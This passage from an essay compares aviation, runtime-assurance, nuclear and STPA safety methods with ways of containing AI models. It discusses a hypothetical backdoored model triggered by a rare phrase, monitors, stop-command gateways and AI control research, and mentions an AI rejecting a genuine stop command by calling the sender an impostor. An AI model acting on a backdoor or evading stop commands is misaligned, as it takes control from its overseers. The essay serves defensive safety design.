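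The stall warning was also designed for a limited range of normal states. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. This rule was meant to prevent false alarms. The stall became so deep that the measured speeds fell below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

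Designers of AI monitors can avoid this mistake by distinguishing "no danger" from "no valid reading". A detector that receives activations unlike any in its training data should report "no valid reading", and the operator should treat that result as unsafe, as ISO/IEC do with uncertain states.

Reducing a system's powers in known steps also applies to AI agents, but authority should probably shift in the opposite direction. When the airspeed readings fail, Airbus's computers give the pilot more authority because their measurements are unreliable. An AI agent should instead get less authority when a monitor on it fails, such as permission to read files but not to change them.

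### A simple controller in reserve

Alternate law left a surprised crew to fly the aircraft. BEA concluded that the warning design and pilot training did not reliably produce the response the safety model depended on. In runtime assurance, by contrast, the fallback is the part engineers have verified most thoroughly. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the system, while a monitor checks at regular intervals whether a simple, verified controller has to take over.

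Let S be a set of states that contains no failures and that the simple controller can keep the system in, whatever the disturbance does. Let u_A be the complex controller's next command, u_B the simple controller's, and f the system's movement up to the next check. The switching condition is:

use u_A if f(x, u_A, d) is in S for every disturbance d that can occur; otherwise use u_B.

If the system starts in S, it stays there, because either the monitor has checked that the complex controller's command keeps it in S or the simple controller keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller chose its command, so it holds even if that controller has a backdoor.

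The less often the monitor checks, the earlier it has to intervene. For the ball in the dip, let S run from −1.05 to 1.05. A simple controller that always pushes towards the bottom with the full force of 0.2 keeps the ball in S if nothing else pushes it. Suppose the complex controller has gone wrong and pushes outwards with the same force. A monitor that checks ten times per unit of time can leave the complex controller running until the ball reaches about 1.02. If the monitor checks only once per unit, the simple controller has to take over at about 0.91.

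To apply this to an AI agent, engineers need a state they can measure, a rule that predicts the effect of each command, and a fallback they have proved safe. None of these is available for the text and activations of a large language model. All three may be available for a server that the agent operates, if the server's software is simple enough. The fallback also has to suit the task. For the agent that is moving a database, the fallback should undo the unfinished move before cutting the connection.

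Kwatny and colleagues also warn that switching between controllers causes problems, as in any system that switches. The simple controller takes over in a state that the complex one has created, so its proof has to cover every state in S, including those it would not have reached itself.

### Planning for a melted core

Nuclear engineers also have fallbacks, but they then ask what happens if those fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* sorts a new plant's possible conditions into classes called plant states. The designer must show something different for each class.

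| Plant state | Expected frequency | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Routine | Radiation doses stay within limits and as low as reasonably achievable |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least once in the plant's life | The plant detects the deviation and returns to normal before it becomes an accident |
| Design basis accident | Typically less than once in 100 years per reactor | Safety systems prevent significant fuel damage, and nobody off the site needs protective measures |
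| Design extension condition without significant fuel damage | Very rare single events, or several failures together | The plant still prevents the core from melting |
| Design extension condition with core melting | Very unlikely, but assumed anyway | The containment holds, and off-site measures limited in time and area are enough to protect the public |

The analysis has to use conservative assumptions for design basis accidents, but best estimates are acceptable for the extension conditions. Accidents beyond the last class would release radioactivity too early for off-site measures to be taken in time, or in amounts too large for limited measures to be enough. The designer has to "practically eliminate" these accidents by showing that they are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. A small calculated probability is not enough by itself, as Joint Project's *Non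 Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), written by non-governmental organisations, also stresses.

The list of classes has grown with experience. The agency added design extension conditions to its requirements in 2012. According to IAEA (2026), the agency later revised those requirements to include lessons from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

The class with core melting is the most useful for the problem of unlisted states. Designers have to assume a melted core even though every earlier safeguard exists to prevent one. They choose a few severe cases that cover the milder ones and design the containment to withstand those, so they do not have to find every sequence of faults that could melt the core. The developers of the stop-command model could do the same. Even without knowing the phrase, they could assume that the model's backdoor is active and ask what the systems around the model would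 then allow it to do.

The IAEA also requires the levels of defence to be independent as far as practicable, and does not accept having several levels as an excuse for weakening one. For an AI model, this is a reason to limit what its commands can do rather than add a second classifier trained on the same conversations as the first.

### Assuming the component may do anything

A few severe cases can cover the rest only if engineers know which cases are the most severe. Nobody knows this for a language model, so the safest assumption is that it may output anything.

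Let O be the outputs the model can actually produce, which nobody can list, and let Y be everything the channel can carry, such as all text up to a maximum length. Let R(O) and R(Y) be the states that the surrounding system can reach when those outputs arrive in any order, and let F be the failure set. Since O is part of Y, R(O) is part of R(Y), and so

if R(Y) contains no state in F, R(O) contains none either.

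This is containment by over-approximation, in which the engineer checks a set of behaviours that is larger than the actual set but easy to describe. The check covers every abnormal state of the model, so nobody has to recognise which one the model is in. It also remains valid after retraining, because new weights change O but not Y. The A330's normal law works similarly, with the pilot as the component that may do anything.

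For the stop-command model, suppose all commands pass through a gateway that is either open or closed. A stop command closes it, only the operator can reopen it, and a closed gateway carries out nothing. Failure here means that the gateway executes a command from the model after a stop. Checking the gateway's two states is enough to show that no text from the model can cause this failure, whether or not the rare phrase has appeared.

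Such a limit also blocks some useful actions. Suppose a shopping agent's user has £1,500 and needs to keep £1,000 to live on. If the agent can spend only from a prepaid card with £500 on it, nothing it writes can take the balance below £1,000. But it also can't buy a £600 fridge, even when that would be sensible and the user would gladly wait a month to replace the savings. A gateway that approved sensible purchases could allow this one, but the guarantee would then depend on the gateway classifying purchases correctly.

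The engineer also has to know every channel through which the model can act. If the model scheduled a job on another machine before the gateway closed, that job will still run. Engineers therefore still need a list for this method, but it is a list of connections, most of which they built themselves. The AI control research programme uses the same worst-case standard, judging safeguards by whether they would hold against a model trying to defeat them.

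### Hazards without a faulty part

Containment can also fail when every part works. If the user in the shopping example has two agents, each with a £500 card on the same account, both can stay within their limits and still take the balance down to £500 between them. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such hazards. It belongs to an approach called STAMP, which treats accidents as failures to keep a system within its safety limits, whether or not any component has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the loops of commands and feedback, identifies unsafe commands, and then looks for reasons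 somebody might give them. STPA starts from the failure, as the calculation of a backward reachable tube does, but it relies on the analyst's judgement instead of equations.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For a stop command these are:

- the operator does not give it when it is needed;
- the operator gives it when stopping causes harm, as in the middle of a database move;
- it comes too early or too late;
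- it stays in force for too short or too long a time.

Many of the reasons Barrett and colleagues list lie outside the model. People may see that they should shut a system down but depend on it too much to do so. A company may relax its safeguards after a period that was quiet only by luck. The AI may also act faster than its human controller can respond, or reject a genuine command by claiming the sender is an impostor.

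Under STPA, a hazard is a condition that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. By this definition, running the stop-command model without an external switch is hazardous even if nobody types the phrase.

The stall warning on Air France 447 shows why the connections between components need separate analysis. The warning and the rule that silenced it at low speeds both worked as designed. The danger came from their combined effect on the pilot, who heard the alarm return whenever he lowered the nose. Belcastro and Jacobson, in *Future Integrated Systems Concept for Preventing Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accidents*, note that loss-of-control accidents more often result from a combination of causes than from one alone, so no single remedy prevents them.

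Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that STPA doesn't guarantee an analyst will find every hazard. Their study covers a single loop with a human controller and leaves out malicious people and interactions between several AI agents. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. STPA is best used alongside containment, to find connections the engineer forgot.

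### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft obey known laws of motion in every state, even a spin, but predicting how they behave in a spin still takes a lot of work. *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, by Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, describes a research effort by NASA and Boeing to build simulations that can make these predictions. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a language model will do with an unfamiliar text without running it.

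An aircraft also has few state variables. Kwatny and colleagues describe theirs with 12 or 13, but still reduced the problem to two, speed and flight path angle, before calculating the safe set. A single layer of a language model has a thousand or more. An aircraft's speed also falls before a stall, which gives some warning. Nuclear designers similarly have to show a margin before any "cliff edge", a point where a small change in conditions has a sudden, severe effect. A trigger phrase is a cliff edge with no measurable margin, because a text that differs from it by one letter may have no effect.

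The biggest difference from AI development is that engineers in these fields rarely design against an adversary. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which sets the design requirements behind the plant states, excludes nuclear security, a subject the agency covers in separate publications. Engineers can estimate how often pipes and pumps will fail by themselves, but not how often an attacker will strike, so AI developers can't copy the classes that depend on frequency. They can copy the rule about the melted core, because it requires designers to assume the accident however unlikely it seems.
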